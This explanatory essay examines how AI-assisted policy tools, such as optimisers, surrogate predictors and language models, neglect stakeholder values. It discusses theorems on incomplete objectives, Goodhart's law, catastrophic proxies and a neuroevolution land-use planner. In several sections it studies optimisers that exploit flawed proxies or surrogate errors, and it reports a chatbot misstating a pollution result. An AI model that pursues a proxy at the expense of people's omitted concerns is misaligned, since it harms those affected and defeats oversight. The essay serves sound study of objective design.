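# How AI systems miss human concerns and values in public-policy decisions

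## What does an AI system do when it recommends a public policy?

AI systems now do some of the calculation that public authorities have long relied on, such as cost-benefit analysis, traffic modelling and flood mapping. They estimate a plan's effects, compare more plans than any office could, and turn figures or residents' letters into readable text. But people first choose the data, list the options and define a good result, and the recommendation depends on those choices as much as on the computation. Stakeholders, the people and groups that a decision affects or that have a right to a say in it, may care about something that nobody included in the data, the options or the definition of a good result.

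### Predictors, optimisers and language models

A predictor estimates an outcome from data. The Alan Turing Institute's *Geospatial AI for Land Use* (2024) presents DemoLand, a prototype predictor that the institute developed with council planners in Newcastle. The model uses fifty-nine features of an urban area to estimate indicators such as air pollution and house prices. Planners can change the land use on a map and compare the new estimates with the old ones.

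An optimiser searches a set of options for the one with the best score. Flecker, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion*, applied one to the Amazon basin, where 158 dams exist or are under construction and another 351 are proposed. Any subset of those 509 sites is a possible plan, so there are 2^509 plans, or roughly 1 followed by 153 zeros. Their algorithm approximates the combinations that do the least environmental damage for each level of generating capacity, without listing every plan.

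A language model produces text, and an authority can use it to summarise residents' comments on a plan, assess an application or draft a policy. The DemoLand team added one as a chatbot. When a user asks whether access to jobs has improved in deprived areas, the language model writes a few lines of code, the software runs them on the predictor's tables, and the language model puts the result into a sentence. The sentence can be wrong even when the table is right. In one of the institute's sample answers, the chatbot presents a change of 0.08 in an air pollution index as a slight improvement in air quality, although a rise in pollution would ordinarily mean worse air. OpenAI has since replaced the models behind that prototype, but systems still typically combine a predictor that supplies numbers, sometimes an optimiser that searches through them, and a language model that explains the results.

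### One valley and four plans

Suppose a regional authority must decide whether a valley should become forest, farmland, a reservoir, or half forest and half farmland. The figures below are invented.

| Plan | Yearly income (millions) | Yearly flood damage downstream (millions) | Households that must move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Farmland | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Reservoir | 7 | 1 | 40 |
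| Half forest, half farmland | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The objective is the quantity the system is instructed to raise or lower. If the authority chooses income minus flood damage, the reservoir scores 6, farmland scores 1 and the other two plans score −1 each. The last column doesn't affect the ranking because the objective doesn't include it.

A constraint is a limit that a recommendation may not cross, no matter how much crossing it would improve the objective. For example, "No household may be forced to move" would rule out the reservoir. Constraints can have large effects. In *Sustainable Hydropower Planning in Gabon* (2022), the objective was revenue, and the optimiser first selected 27 projects that would have cut the basin's free-flowing river from 15,025 to 4,227 kilometres. With a more cautious electricity price, it selected ten projects, which left 9,150 kilometres. The planners then required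 at least 12,000 kilometres, and the best remaining plan left the entire Ivindo sub-basin untouched.

It also matters whether a value enters as an objective or as a constraint. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) compares two cities. One lets private firms maximise profit, provided they serve poor districts to an agreed level. The other maximises access to transport within a budget. Both cities care about access and money, but the firms in the first have no reason to provide more than the agreed level of service.

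*Optimization of Closed-Loop Pumped-Storage Hydropower Siting* (Albuquerque, Kelman and colleagues, 2026) describes software from PSR, a Brazilian consultancy, for siting pairs of reservoirs that store electricity by pumping water uphill. The reservoir objective is to minimize the cost of excavation, embankments and water conduits, subject to the constraints that a reservoir has a minimum volume and forms one connected piece. For a site in Rio de Janeiro State, the program took 320 seconds to find a layout that reduced the project's cost from 774 to 727 million dollars. Maps of indigenous lands are an optional layer, used to "flag regulatory risks". The wider software scores social and environmental impacts, but the reservoir objective does not include them.

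A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Income in the table is a proxy for whether families in the valley can make a decent living, but it could rise while most of them lose their livelihoods to one large farm. *Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from child welfare. Staff who screen reports of maltreatment have to decide whether a child is in danger now, while their tool predicts whether the child will be placed outside the home in the long term. The tool could predict placement accurately and still not tell staff whether the child is in immediate danger.

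The figures in the table have to be predicted, because nobody can flood a valley just to measure the effects. A detailed simulation may be too slow to run for thousands of plans, so engineers train a surrogate model, which predicts outcomes quickly enough for a search to test many policies. DemoLand's predictor plays nearly this role. Without information on location, the model built on the fifty-nine features accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in house prices. Once the team added each area's location, that rose to 88 per cent. Location clearly helps to predict what a house costs today, but it is less clear that it helps to predict what the house would cost beside a new park, which is the kind of prediction a search over plans needs.

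When there are several objectives and no agreed way to merge them, an optimiser can return a Pareto front, the set of options for which any switch that improves one objective worsens another. On income and flood damage alone, the reservoir beats both forest and the half-and-half plan on both counts, so the front consists of the reservoir and farmland. If the number of households that must move is added as a third objective, all four plans are on the front. Which options are on a Pareto front therefore depends on which objectives are included. Puzzoli and colleagues (2025), in the Evo* 2025 volume of late-breaking abstracts, computed one for Amazon dams from energy and carbon emissions only, so a dam's effect on fish has no bearing on its place there. Flecker and colleagues used five environmental criteria alongside energy.

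A Pareto front leaves the choice of plan open. At 80 gigawatts of capacity, Flecker and colleagues found about thirty equally optimal sets of dams with very different environmental profiles, and left the weighting of the criteria to society and its decision-makers. Other tools also make the choice. The land-use optimiser in *From Accessibility to Allocation* (2026) has three objectives and selects the plan nearest to an ideal point where all three equal zero. Such a distance rule fixes how much gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another, even though it looks neutral.

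Applying a constraint only after the search can also leave out permissible plans. *Constraint-aware Pareto Optimization for Tree-Structured Networks* (Grimson, Qu and colleagues, 2025) showed for hydropower that a plan which breaks a constraint can beat a permissible one on every objective, so a search run without the constraint discards the permissible plan. In the valley, a search on income and flood damage discards the forest and half-and-half plans because the reservoir beats them on both. If the authority then forbids moving any household, it has to reject the reservoir and is left with only farmland, even though the forest and half-and-half plans were also permissible.

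### What people may care about in the valley

Some concerns are about outcomes, such as income or flood risk. Others are about distribution, as when the town downstream gets dry cellars but forty households upstream lose their homes. People also care about procedure, above all whether anyone heard them before the decision. They have rights, attachments to the place itself, and memories of past promises. An earlier government, for example, may have moved these same families once and promised never to do it again.

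Some of these concerns fit the table better than others. Outcomes and distribution are properties of a plan, so an analyst can at least try to add a column for them. The table doesn't show whether people were given a hearing, because a reservoir would have the same row of figures whether it followed an open inquiry or a decree. A promise depends on past events, which a forecast of the plan's effects normally doesn't include.

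In 2022, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews research for governments, published an assessment of how people value nature. Its *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* (Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instrumental, intrinsic and relational values. Something has instrumental value as a means to an end. The valley's river, for example, supplies fish to sell and water for crops. Intrinsic value is the worth of a species or habitat regardless of its use to people. Relational value is the worth of a relationship with a place, such as belonging, duty or ancestry. A family that has fished the river for five generations may value being a fishing family there, and an equal income from a job in town would not replace that.

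Relational values can inform actual decisions. *Diverse values of nature for sustainability* (2023), a journal article on the same assessment, describes the restoration of Chilika Lagoon in India, where monitoring covered the veneration of religious sites and the relationship between fishers and dolphins, as well as water flow and incomes. Such cases are rare in the research record. Of the valuation studies from 2010 to 2020 that IPBES reviewed, 74 per cent focused on instrumental values, 20 per cent on intrinsic values and 6 per cent on relational ones. Those shares reflect what researchers set out to measure, not what residents care about most. An AI system that draws its data from this literature will probably inherit the imbalance. AI did not create this neglect. Sixty-two per cent of valuation studies involved no stakeholders, and fewer than 5 per cent document any effect on a decision.

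Some values have no common measure. Pascual and colleagues give the example of a project that creates jobs but destroys sacred sites. They propose that decision-makers consider the two effects side by side, in discussion with the people affected. Some of those people may hold what psychologists call a protected value, one they refuse to trade for money or other goods.

### Four ways for a recommendation to fail

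Residents who object to the reservoir may have any of four complaints, and each calls for a different remedy.

The system may lack a fact. For example, if the rock under the dam is porous, the reservoir would cut flood damage only to 7 million a year, not 1 million. The reservoir's score would then drop from 6 to 0, and farmland would score higher. A geological survey or a better predictor would correct the error. The gains from such corrections can be very large. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found in each case that the benefits came at no net cost to the government. They argued for more development and careful evaluation, but did not recommend that governments adopt the tools immediately.

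The system may leave out a concern. The objective of income minus flood damage leaves out the forty households, and would do so even if every forecast were perfect. Laufer and colleagues point out that such an omission can be careless or deliberate, and that nobody can tell which from the mathematics alone. An omission can also be openly acknowledged and made for practical reasons. Flecker and colleagues chose their five criteria because they could estimate them at every dam site, and they wrote that social, political and economic objectives still had to be included. One of them, the computer scientist Carla Gomes, described the method in Mongabay's *AI model shows how Amazon dams can be made less environmentally damaging* (2022) as an initial filter and no substitute for field work with traditional communities. That description is fair, but a filter still determines which dams the communities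 get to discuss. In the same article, the ecologist Philip Fearnside objected to the list of options itself, arguing that Brazil should reject every Amazon dam above 10 megawatts and turn to wind and solar power.

The system may include the concern but give it a weight that people reject. A weight is the number that multiplies a criterion before all the criteria are added into one score. If the authority charges the reservoir 50,000 a year for each household it moves, the reservoir's score falls from 6 to 4, and it still wins. Farmland overtakes it only above 125,000 per household. Surveys of rock or rainfall cannot settle which price is right, and some families will say that no price is. Equal weights do not avoid the problem. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) sets out a formula that rescales harm, cost and the public's rating of a policy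 to the same spread, then combines them, assuming equal weights. A citizen who thinks severe harm should count for far more than cost has reason to object to that formula, even though it includes both.

Lastly, the system, or whoever runs it, may have no right to make the decision. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the example of someone who is much better with money than a friend. Skill, good intentions and a sound procedure still wouldn't give that person the right to manage the friend's finances. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that accuracy and fairness concern how someone uses power, and that the question of who may hold it comes first. They also assume that powers which are already legitimate need no fresh authorisation. In the valley, then, an elected council that uses an optimiser as a calculator may be acting legitimately, but an outside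 firm that writes the objective makes a policy choice that no one authorised it to make.

Better prediction fixes only missing facts. An optimiser picks the plan x with the largest sum of p(s | x) × u(s) over all outcomes s, where p(s | x) is the probability that the plan leads to outcome s, and u(s) is the worth of that outcome according to the objective. Better prediction improves p, but it doesn't add a missing concern to u or change the weights inside u. The formula also doesn't cover who may choose u or act on the answer. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) make the same distinction in economic terms, treating recent AI as an improvement in prediction and reserving the word "judgment" for the work of determining the payoffs.

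There are two serious objections to drawing the line so sharply. First, an authority could use a predictor to forecast the weights residents would choose, which would turn part of the dispute over weights into a question of fact. It would still have to decide whose weights count and how to combine those of the town with those of the forty households. Second, some philosophers hold that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative, and on that view a more accurate system does strengthen its operator's claim to decide. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) takes the intermediate position that advice is legitimate if its justification convinces the people it advises and if the adviser has actively sought out as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. Accurate forecasts help convince people, but somebody still has to go to the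 valley and ask for counterarguments.

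## Why does a concern left out of the objective lose ground?

An omitted concern, something stakeholders care about that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints, usually loses ground during optimisation, even though nothing in the system is directed against it. Leaving a harm out of the objective gives it a weight of zero, so the optimiser will often cause a lot of it for a small gain elsewhere. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of the mistakes that language models make when they write optimisation models, gives the example of a staffing plan that omits the cost of firing people. The solver treats layoffs as free and may repeatedly fire and rehire workers to adjust capacity.

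### A model of an incomplete objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this kind of omission makes people worse off. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s1, s2, ..., sL), one for each attribute that people value, such as income or clean water. The value people place on a state, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. A function C(s) measures how heavily a state draws on finite resources, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every attribute, because more of any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

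The objective includes only J of the L attributes because people care about too many things to list and some are very hard to measure. The system changes the state bit by bit, staying within the resource limit, until its score is as high as the limit permits. The results require no further assumptions about how the system searches, so they hold for a crude algorithm as well as a sophisticated one, provided it reaches that score.

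If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state (Theorem 1). Suppose the process has settled while one omitted attribute, say access to grazing land, is still above its floor. Reducing that access slightly doesn't change the score, because the objective doesn't include it, but it lowers C, which frees some resources. Those resources can be used to raise an attribute that the objective does include. The new state is possible and has a higher score, so the process cannot have settled on the old one.

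The omitted concern loses ground because the resources it uses would raise the score if they were used elsewhere. This does not always leave people worse off overall. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) examines the model and gives a counterexample. Two attributes, x and y, can add up to at most 5. People value a state at x + 2y, and the objective includes only y. The system puts everything into y, which is also what the people would have chosen.

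### Four concerns in one valley

The following example uses invented numbers. A valley has four attributes: carbon storage, farm income, grazing access and undisturbed burial grounds. None can fall below 0, their squares can add up to at most 100, and the total value of a state of the valley is the sum of the four. Because of the squaring, each further unit of an attribute uses more resources than the last. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units of resources, while going from 6 to 7 uses 13. The objective includes only carbon storage and farm income.

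| Carbon, income, grazing, burial grounds | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimisation helps people, because carbon and farm income are scarce and moving resources towards them raises the total from 16 to 20. After (5, 5, 5, 5), moving more resources the same way lowers the total while the score keeps rising, so an official who watches only the score would not see the total fall. The trade-off is worst at the last step. Giving up the final unit of grazing and the final unit of burial grounds frees just 2 units of resources, enough to raise carbon and income by 0.07 each. This raises the score by 0.14 but lowers the total by 1.86.

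The total also doesn't show who loses. People who graze animals in the valley and families whose ancestors are buried there lose from the first step, while the total is still rising. Anyone who treats the burial grounds as a protected value would reject the total itself, because it lets enough farm income make up for any number of disturbed graves.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's original version of this example, a website recommends content, with the same limit of 100 on the squares. The four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers include only the first two in the objective because the others are harder to measure. In the simulation, the total rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting level whichever two attributes the objective included.

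### How large can the loss become?

In the valley, the floor at zero stops the total from falling below 14.1. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which there is no such limit, so that optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes total value down to any given level u or below, however low u is. First, at every level u, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. This tends to hold when each attribute matters less, or takes more resources to increase, the more of it there already is. Second, an omitted attribute must have a low enough floor that it can keep falling. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that where the first condition fails, the loss is not guaranteed for at least one incomplete objective.

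A sum of squares can't show unlimited loss because it doesn't measure resource use correctly below zero. A burial-ground score of −5 would use as much as a score of 5. Another of Neth's examples can be extended to show unlimited loss. Two attributes, x and y, must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and people value x + y. The best state has both at about 3.3, for a total of 6.6. If the objective includes only x and y has a floor of 0, the system ends with x at 4.25 and a total of 4.25. With a floor of −10, x rises to 4.32 and the total falls to −5.7. With a floor of −100, x is still 4.32 and the total is −95.7, so compared with the floor of 0, the system has given up 100 units of y to gain 0.07 in x.

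Neth has two objections to resting the argument on Theorem 2. First, floors may not be low, in which case an incomplete objective can leave people better off than before. For example, a system that starts at x = 2 and y = 2, a total of 4, ends at 4.25 when the floor is 0. Second, the theorem's first condition excludes every measure of value that has a worst possible level, but a bad proxy can clearly harm people even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

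Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimisation ends in a state worse than the present one. The condition needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, without numerical values. In the four-attribute valley, the best state without any undisturbed burial grounds has the other three attributes at about 5.8 and a total of 17.3, so a valley that starts above 17.3 meets Neth's condition. The valley at (1, 1, 7, 7) doesn't, since its total is 16, but optimisation still leaves it worse off, so the condition isn't necessary for harm.

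Neth's condition is the more useful of the two for policy. Unlimited loss sounds far-fetched for a land-use plan, since grazing can't fall below zero. An authority can instead ask residents whether any amount of carbon and income would make up for having no undisturbed graves left. If they say no, and some graves are undisturbed today, the condition holds.

### Two remedies and a rule for stopping

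Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to hold every omitted attribute at its present level. Any rise in the score then raises total value, because nothing else has changed. In the valley at (1, 1, 7, 7), this prevents harm but also any improvement, since grazing and burial grounds, at 7 each, together use 98 of the 100 units of resources. From (1, 1, 5, 5), where almost half the resources are idle, the same rule would lead straight to (5, 5, 5, 5).

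It is hard to know which conditions to keep fixed. Someone who can write the constraint "grazing access must not fall" has already noticed grazing, so it is no longer an omitted concern. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by limiting how much a system changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do reliably.

The second remedy is to revise the objective as the system runs. At regular intervals, people look at the current state and either supply a new objective or switch the system off. To choose the new objective, they need to know what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the sensitivity of each attribute. This is the extra value from putting a little more of the resources into attribute i, or (∂U/∂s_i) ÷ (∂C/∂s_i). In the valley, one more unit of any attribute adds 1 to the total and uses resources at the rate 2s, so the sensitivity is 1/(2s).

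At (1, 1, 7, 7), carbon and income have a sensitivity of 1/2, while grazing and burial grounds have 1/14. A unit of resources therefore adds seven times as much to carbon or income as to the other two, and an objective made of only carbon and income moves resources in the right direction. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities equal 1/10, so no shift of resources can raise the total, and the system should stop. If it continues to (7, 7, 1, 1), the sensitivities have swapped, and each unit of resources it moves loses seven times as much as it gains.

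Theorem 3 guarantees that if the objective consists of the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, then close enough to the current state, any change that raises the score also raises total value. The guarantee requires the system to be efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes in the objective. Without that requirement, a system could wreck the burial grounds for a tiny gain in carbon, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off at once. The system also has to change the state slowly enough for people to review it before it leaves the region where the guarantee holds.

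Combining the remedies takes the valley to its best state. At each stage, the objective includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the rest fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), it could first trade grazing for carbon, reaching (5, 1, 5, 7) and a total of 18. Trading burial grounds for income then gives (5, 5, 5, 5) and a total of 20.

Neth objects that this procedure assumes too much. People use proxies because they can't measure everything they value, but the procedure requires them to measure every attribute at some stage and to know how much each one matters. This criticism of the theorem is correct. In practice, though, there are established methods for asking people which attribute they would like more of now, which is a much easier question than what all the attributes are worth.

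Neth also offers a weaker procedure that needs less knowledge: optimise the best proxy available, watch whether things are improving overall, and stop when they get worse. Neth finds this plausible for public policy but lists several ways it could go wrong. Harm may appear late, something other than the policy may have caused it, and an authority may have legal or institutional reasons to carry on anyway.

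Both procedures let people correct a mistake after they see it. The model allows a valley at (7, 7, 1, 1) to return to (5, 5, 5, 5), but nobody can restore a burial ground once a reservoir has covered it. Most policy optimisers, however, work on a draft, and the real valley doesn't change until someone approves the plan. Residents can examine the draft at several stages, when changing the objective still takes little work.

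Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how much value would be lost by using the incomplete objective. Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as the difference in value between the best possible state and the state that the proxy leads to. In the valley, it is 20 − 14.1, or 5.9. If finding out about grazing and burial grounds costs less than 5.9, measured in the same units, the authority should pay for it. The actual proxy loss is the difference between the starting point and the result, which is 16 − 14.1, or 1.9. An authority that only compares the plan with the present will underestimate the value of better information.

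### Objectives that include everything and still fail

Adding every omitted attribute to the objective may not solve the problem. Neth points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy can include every attribute and still be too simple, for example by adding up two attributes without weights when people care about one much more than the other.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. In one example, a system buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives of this kind score highest when the system sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

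Their result depends on the Pareto front over the attributes that people value. If at least one state on the front is worth some level η or less to people, then some proxy that includes every attribute will still drive the value people get down to η or below. If every state on the front is worth more than η, no such proxy can do that much damage.

In the valley, the size of the error in the weights matters a great deal. If the objective gives carbon and income twice the weight of grazing and burial grounds, the system ends with a total of 19.0, close to the best possible 20. With ten times the weight, the total is 15.5. Leaving both grazing and burial grounds out gives 14.1, so including them with a tiny weight is only a little better. A badly shaped objective can be worse than an omission. For example, an objective that adds twice the square of carbon to the squares of the other three attributes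 increases when any of the four does, but its highest score is at (10, 0, 0, 0), where the total is 10.

Cross and colleagues also asked how small a proxy's error can be while still making it catastrophic, meaning that strong enough optimisation leads to the outcome people rate worst. If the number of possible outcomes is finite and people rate none of them as perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic when it is wrong about just one. In their railway example, a system controls two switches, which gives four possible settings. Its scores match people's values for three settings, but it gives the top score to the fourth, where two trains collide. If people rate some outcomes as perfect, a catastrophic proxy generally has to be wrong about all of those and one more. With 100 outcomes, 9 of them perfect, that means an error rate of at least 10 per cent.

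The result is worse when outcomes vary continuously, because some catastrophic proxy will pass a test however closely the test requires it to match people's values. Cross and colleagues construct one by copying people's values almost everywhere and adding a very thin spike at the outcome people like least, which gives that outcome the highest score.

These theorems prove that such proxies exist, but not that they are likely, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody deliberately builds a flood model with a spike at the worst possible outcome, and estimating how often training produces one would require a probability distribution over proxies, which their model doesn't have. For public policy, the more practical lesson is that testing can miss such a proxy when there are too many plans to check. Anyone can check the scores of four railway settings by eye. But in a search over the 2^509 possible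 sets of Amazon dams, a proxy could score every plan correctly in any sample that an authority could feasibly check, and still be wrong about the plan it ranks first.

### Strong, weak and benign forms of Goodhart's law

Policy-makers knew a version of this problem, Goodhart's law, long before AI. The law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark, about monetary policy, in 1975. Keith Hoskin later reworded it, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

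Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write a score as the goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ, and study how the goal changes among cases scoring above a threshold m as m rises. In the best case, the score stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the score stops distinguishing the top candidates, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

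Which of these happens depends on how the goal and the discrepancy vary. If both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the effect is benign, and a higher score still means a better result. For example, if the goal's variance is four times the discrepancy's and the two are uncorrelated, the goal averages about 0.8 × m at high thresholds.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of a strong effect, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, so extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Large discrepancies also tend to occur when the goal's value is low. Choosing very high scores therefore mostly selects for large discrepancies, and the goal's average value shrinks towards zero. In one version of the example, doubling the score threshold cuts that average to a quarter.

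In a land-use decision, the discrepancy is whatever the score leaves out. If the omitted effects are modest and similar from plan to plan, choosing the plan with the top score does little harm. It is dangerous when a few plans do enormous unrecorded damage and score well because of it. For example, a reservoir may be cheap because it floods the flat land where people live, and a ranking by cost would then put the most damaging sites near the top.

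Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance which form of the law applies, or where further optimisation starts to do harm. Finding out would require knowing how the discrepancy is distributed, which requires a formula for the true goal, and nobody has one. For general-purpose AI, the subject of their paper, they consider the strong effect a plausible default because the objective omits so many things that people care about. An authority comparing land-use plans can't write down the true goal either, but it is in a better position because it can show residents the ten highest-scoring plans and ask what is wrong with them.

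*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that whether a proxy becomes harmful depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment. It recommends testing a proxy under the same pressure that it will face in use. A correlation in past data is weak evidence that a proxy will remain reliable, because nobody was choosing plans to raise the proxy when the data were collected.

### Short menus and limited optimisation

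Many public decisions don't meet the conditions of Theorem 1. Its proof relies on repeatedly giving up a little grazing for a little more carbon, which a council choosing among four plans can't do. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), for example, describes UK government appraisal as comparing the costs and benefits of shortlisted options.

On a short menu of plans, an omitted concern need not fall to its minimum, and the loss can't exceed that of the worst plan listed. But the omission can still determine which plan is chosen. If the menu for the four-attribute valley contains only (1, 1, 7, 7) and (5, 5, 5, 5), an objective of carbon plus income selects the second, which is the best possible state. If (7, 7, 1, 1) is added to the menu, the objective selects that instead.

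How the options were generated also matters. A government could easily use the equally optimal sets of dams from Flecker and colleagues' search as its shortlist, and any concern left out of that search could then have lost ground before officials saw any options. A planning system that learns by trying many thousands of layouts fits the model even more closely.

Officials can also decline to maximise the score. HM Treasury's *New Green Book to ensure that investment in all parts* announced the latest UK guidance on appraisal. It rules out using benefit-cost ratios as a crude pass/fail test and promises ministers a more rounded assessment than a single headline number. A minister can then reject the top-scoring plan for a reason the score leaves out. However, the announcement only states an intention, and a headline number may keep its influence despite the guidance.

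Another remedy is to optimise less. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends towards catastrophe. But they also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Even if an objective can carry only a little information about what people value, some such objective, optimised to a limited degree, gives a better result than the starting point. The proof requires that some of the policies that look equally good at the start are better than others. Designers can limit optimisation by stopping early or by penalising plans that depart too far from a baseline. Marklund and colleagues add that most known cases of systems exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless, and that designers could typically fix the objective afterwards.

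In the valley, the total stays at or above its starting level of 16 until the score reaches 14, about 99 per cent of the way from the lowest score to the highest. Stopping a little short of the maximum would avoid the overall loss, but it would not protect the people who use the grazing land, who by then have lost six-sevenths of it.

*New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents Jessica Taylor's proposal for handling objectives that leave out some of what their operators care about. Taylor's "quantilizer" picks at random from a top share of the ranked options, such as the best tenth, instead of always taking the highest-ranked one. A council could ask to see the whole top tenth of options for a dam and let residents debate them, since it could hardly choose one at random.

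Some omitted concerns are safe for a simpler reason, which is that pursuing the stated objective happens to protect them too. The model leaves this out because it assumes that every attribute competes with the others for resources. If the cheapest way to store carbon in the valley is to leave the old forest standing, and the burial grounds lie inside it, then an objective that includes only carbon also protects the graves. They lose that protection once the optimiser finds a fast-growing plantation that stores more carbon on the same land.

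## How do people's concerns drop out of a land-use planning system?

Carbon is also the main objective of a real, global land-use planner, which Young, Francon and colleagues (2025) describe in *Discovering effective policies for land-use planning with neuroevolution*. The planner recommends how much of any area should be forest, cropland, pasture or grazed natural land. Most of the team works at the AI laboratory of Cognizant, an IT services company. The planner is the first application of Project Resilience, a volunteer effort hosted by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The team first presented the planner in 2023 and published the latest version of the paper in a journal in May 2025.

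### From land records to a carbon forecast

The planner's land data come from the Land-Use Harmonization dataset (LUH2), which divides the world into cells a quarter of a degree on each side, or about 28 kilometres across at the equator. For each cell and year, LUH2 gives the percentage of land in eight categories. Primary forest and other primary vegetation are land that people haven't farmed or logged since the simulated record began. Secondary forest and other secondary vegetation are recovering from farming or logging. The other four are cities, crops, managed pasture and rangeland, which is natural land where animals graze.

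The carbon figures come from a model, BLUE (Bookkeeping of Land-Use Emissions), which assumes a typical amount of carbon in the plants and soil of each vegetation type. When land use changes, BLUE calculates how much carbon the change will release or absorb over the following decades. The planner assigns that whole amount to the year of the change and expresses it in tonnes of carbon per hectare.

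BLUE is too slow to run on every plan in a search. Researchers therefore ran it in advance on land-use changes from 1850 to 2022, and Young and colleagues trained surrogate models on the results. They tested three kinds on about 2.4 million records from 2012 to 2021 that they had held out of the training data. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had a mean error of 0.045 tonnes per hectare, compared with 0.050 for a neural network and 0.074 for a linear formula.

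The team chose the neural network even though the random forest was slightly more accurate, because the random forest underestimated the effects of large changes. Such changes are rare in the historical record but common in the plans that a search produces. The neural network handled them better, and when the team tested it on complete conversions from one land use to another, it generally matched BLUE on which conversions release carbon and which absorb it. The choice was sensible, but the error of 0.050 was measured on changes that actually happened, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts are for a plan that would convert a fifth of the land at once.

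### How the search produces a policy

The recommendations come from another, much smaller neural network. It takes twelve numbers about a cell (the eight land-use percentages, latitude, longitude, area and the year) and outputs a new percentage for each of the five categories the planner may change. One such network is a complete policy for the world, because it can produce recommendations for any cell.

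Nobody knows the right answer for a cell, so the team couldn't train these networks on correct examples and evolved them instead. The software starts with 100 networks, applies each one to a fixed sample of the data and scores it on predicted carbon emissions and the share of land that changes use, where lower is better for both. It keeps the better networks, combines them, makes random alterations and repeats the process for 100 generations. The result is a Pareto front of policies that runs from no change to forest almost everywhere, and a decision-maker picks one.

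The team put two handmade policies into the first generation. One changes nothing, and the other turns as much land as possible into secondary forest. Without them, the search failed to find half of the Pareto front, including the small changes a government would be most likely to consider. Young and colleagues present adding such policies as a way to include human expertise. The team could add a plan drawn up by farmers or herders in the same way, but it would influence only the starting point, and the search would discard it if it scored badly on carbon and land change.

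The designers also set two limits. No policy may change primary vegetation, because land that people have cleared can never become primary again. Policies also can't shrink or expand cities. Project Resilience explains on the planner's page that other decision-makers are responsible for cities.

### A better average from unequal changes

Young and colleagues compared the evolved policies with two simple rules that convert land to secondary forest, up to a set limit in each cell. The "even" rule takes land from all other uses in equal proportion. The "perfect" rule takes land first from the use whose conversion saves the most carbon according to the linear formula, then from the use that saves the next most.

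Their overall measure was hypervolume. It uses a chart with the share of land changed on one axis and carbon emissions on the other, where lower is better on both. A method's hypervolume is the fraction of the chart's points that at least one of its policies beats on both axes. The evolved policies scored 0.616, the perfect rule 0.566 and the even rule 0.512. The evolved policies did better at moderate amounts of change. The rules did slightly better at small amounts, and all three methods recommended forest nearly everywhere at very large amounts.

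One evolved policy from the middle of the range changes 19.7 per cent of the land on average and absorbs 18 tonnes of carbon per hectare. The two rules each change 19.8 per cent, with the perfect rule absorbing 14 tonnes per hectare and the even rule 12. Nobody has carried out any of these plans, so the carbon figures are forecasts from the surrogate. Part of the evolved policies' lead may come from exploiting the surrogate's errors, because, unlike the rules, they had 100 generations to adapt to it.

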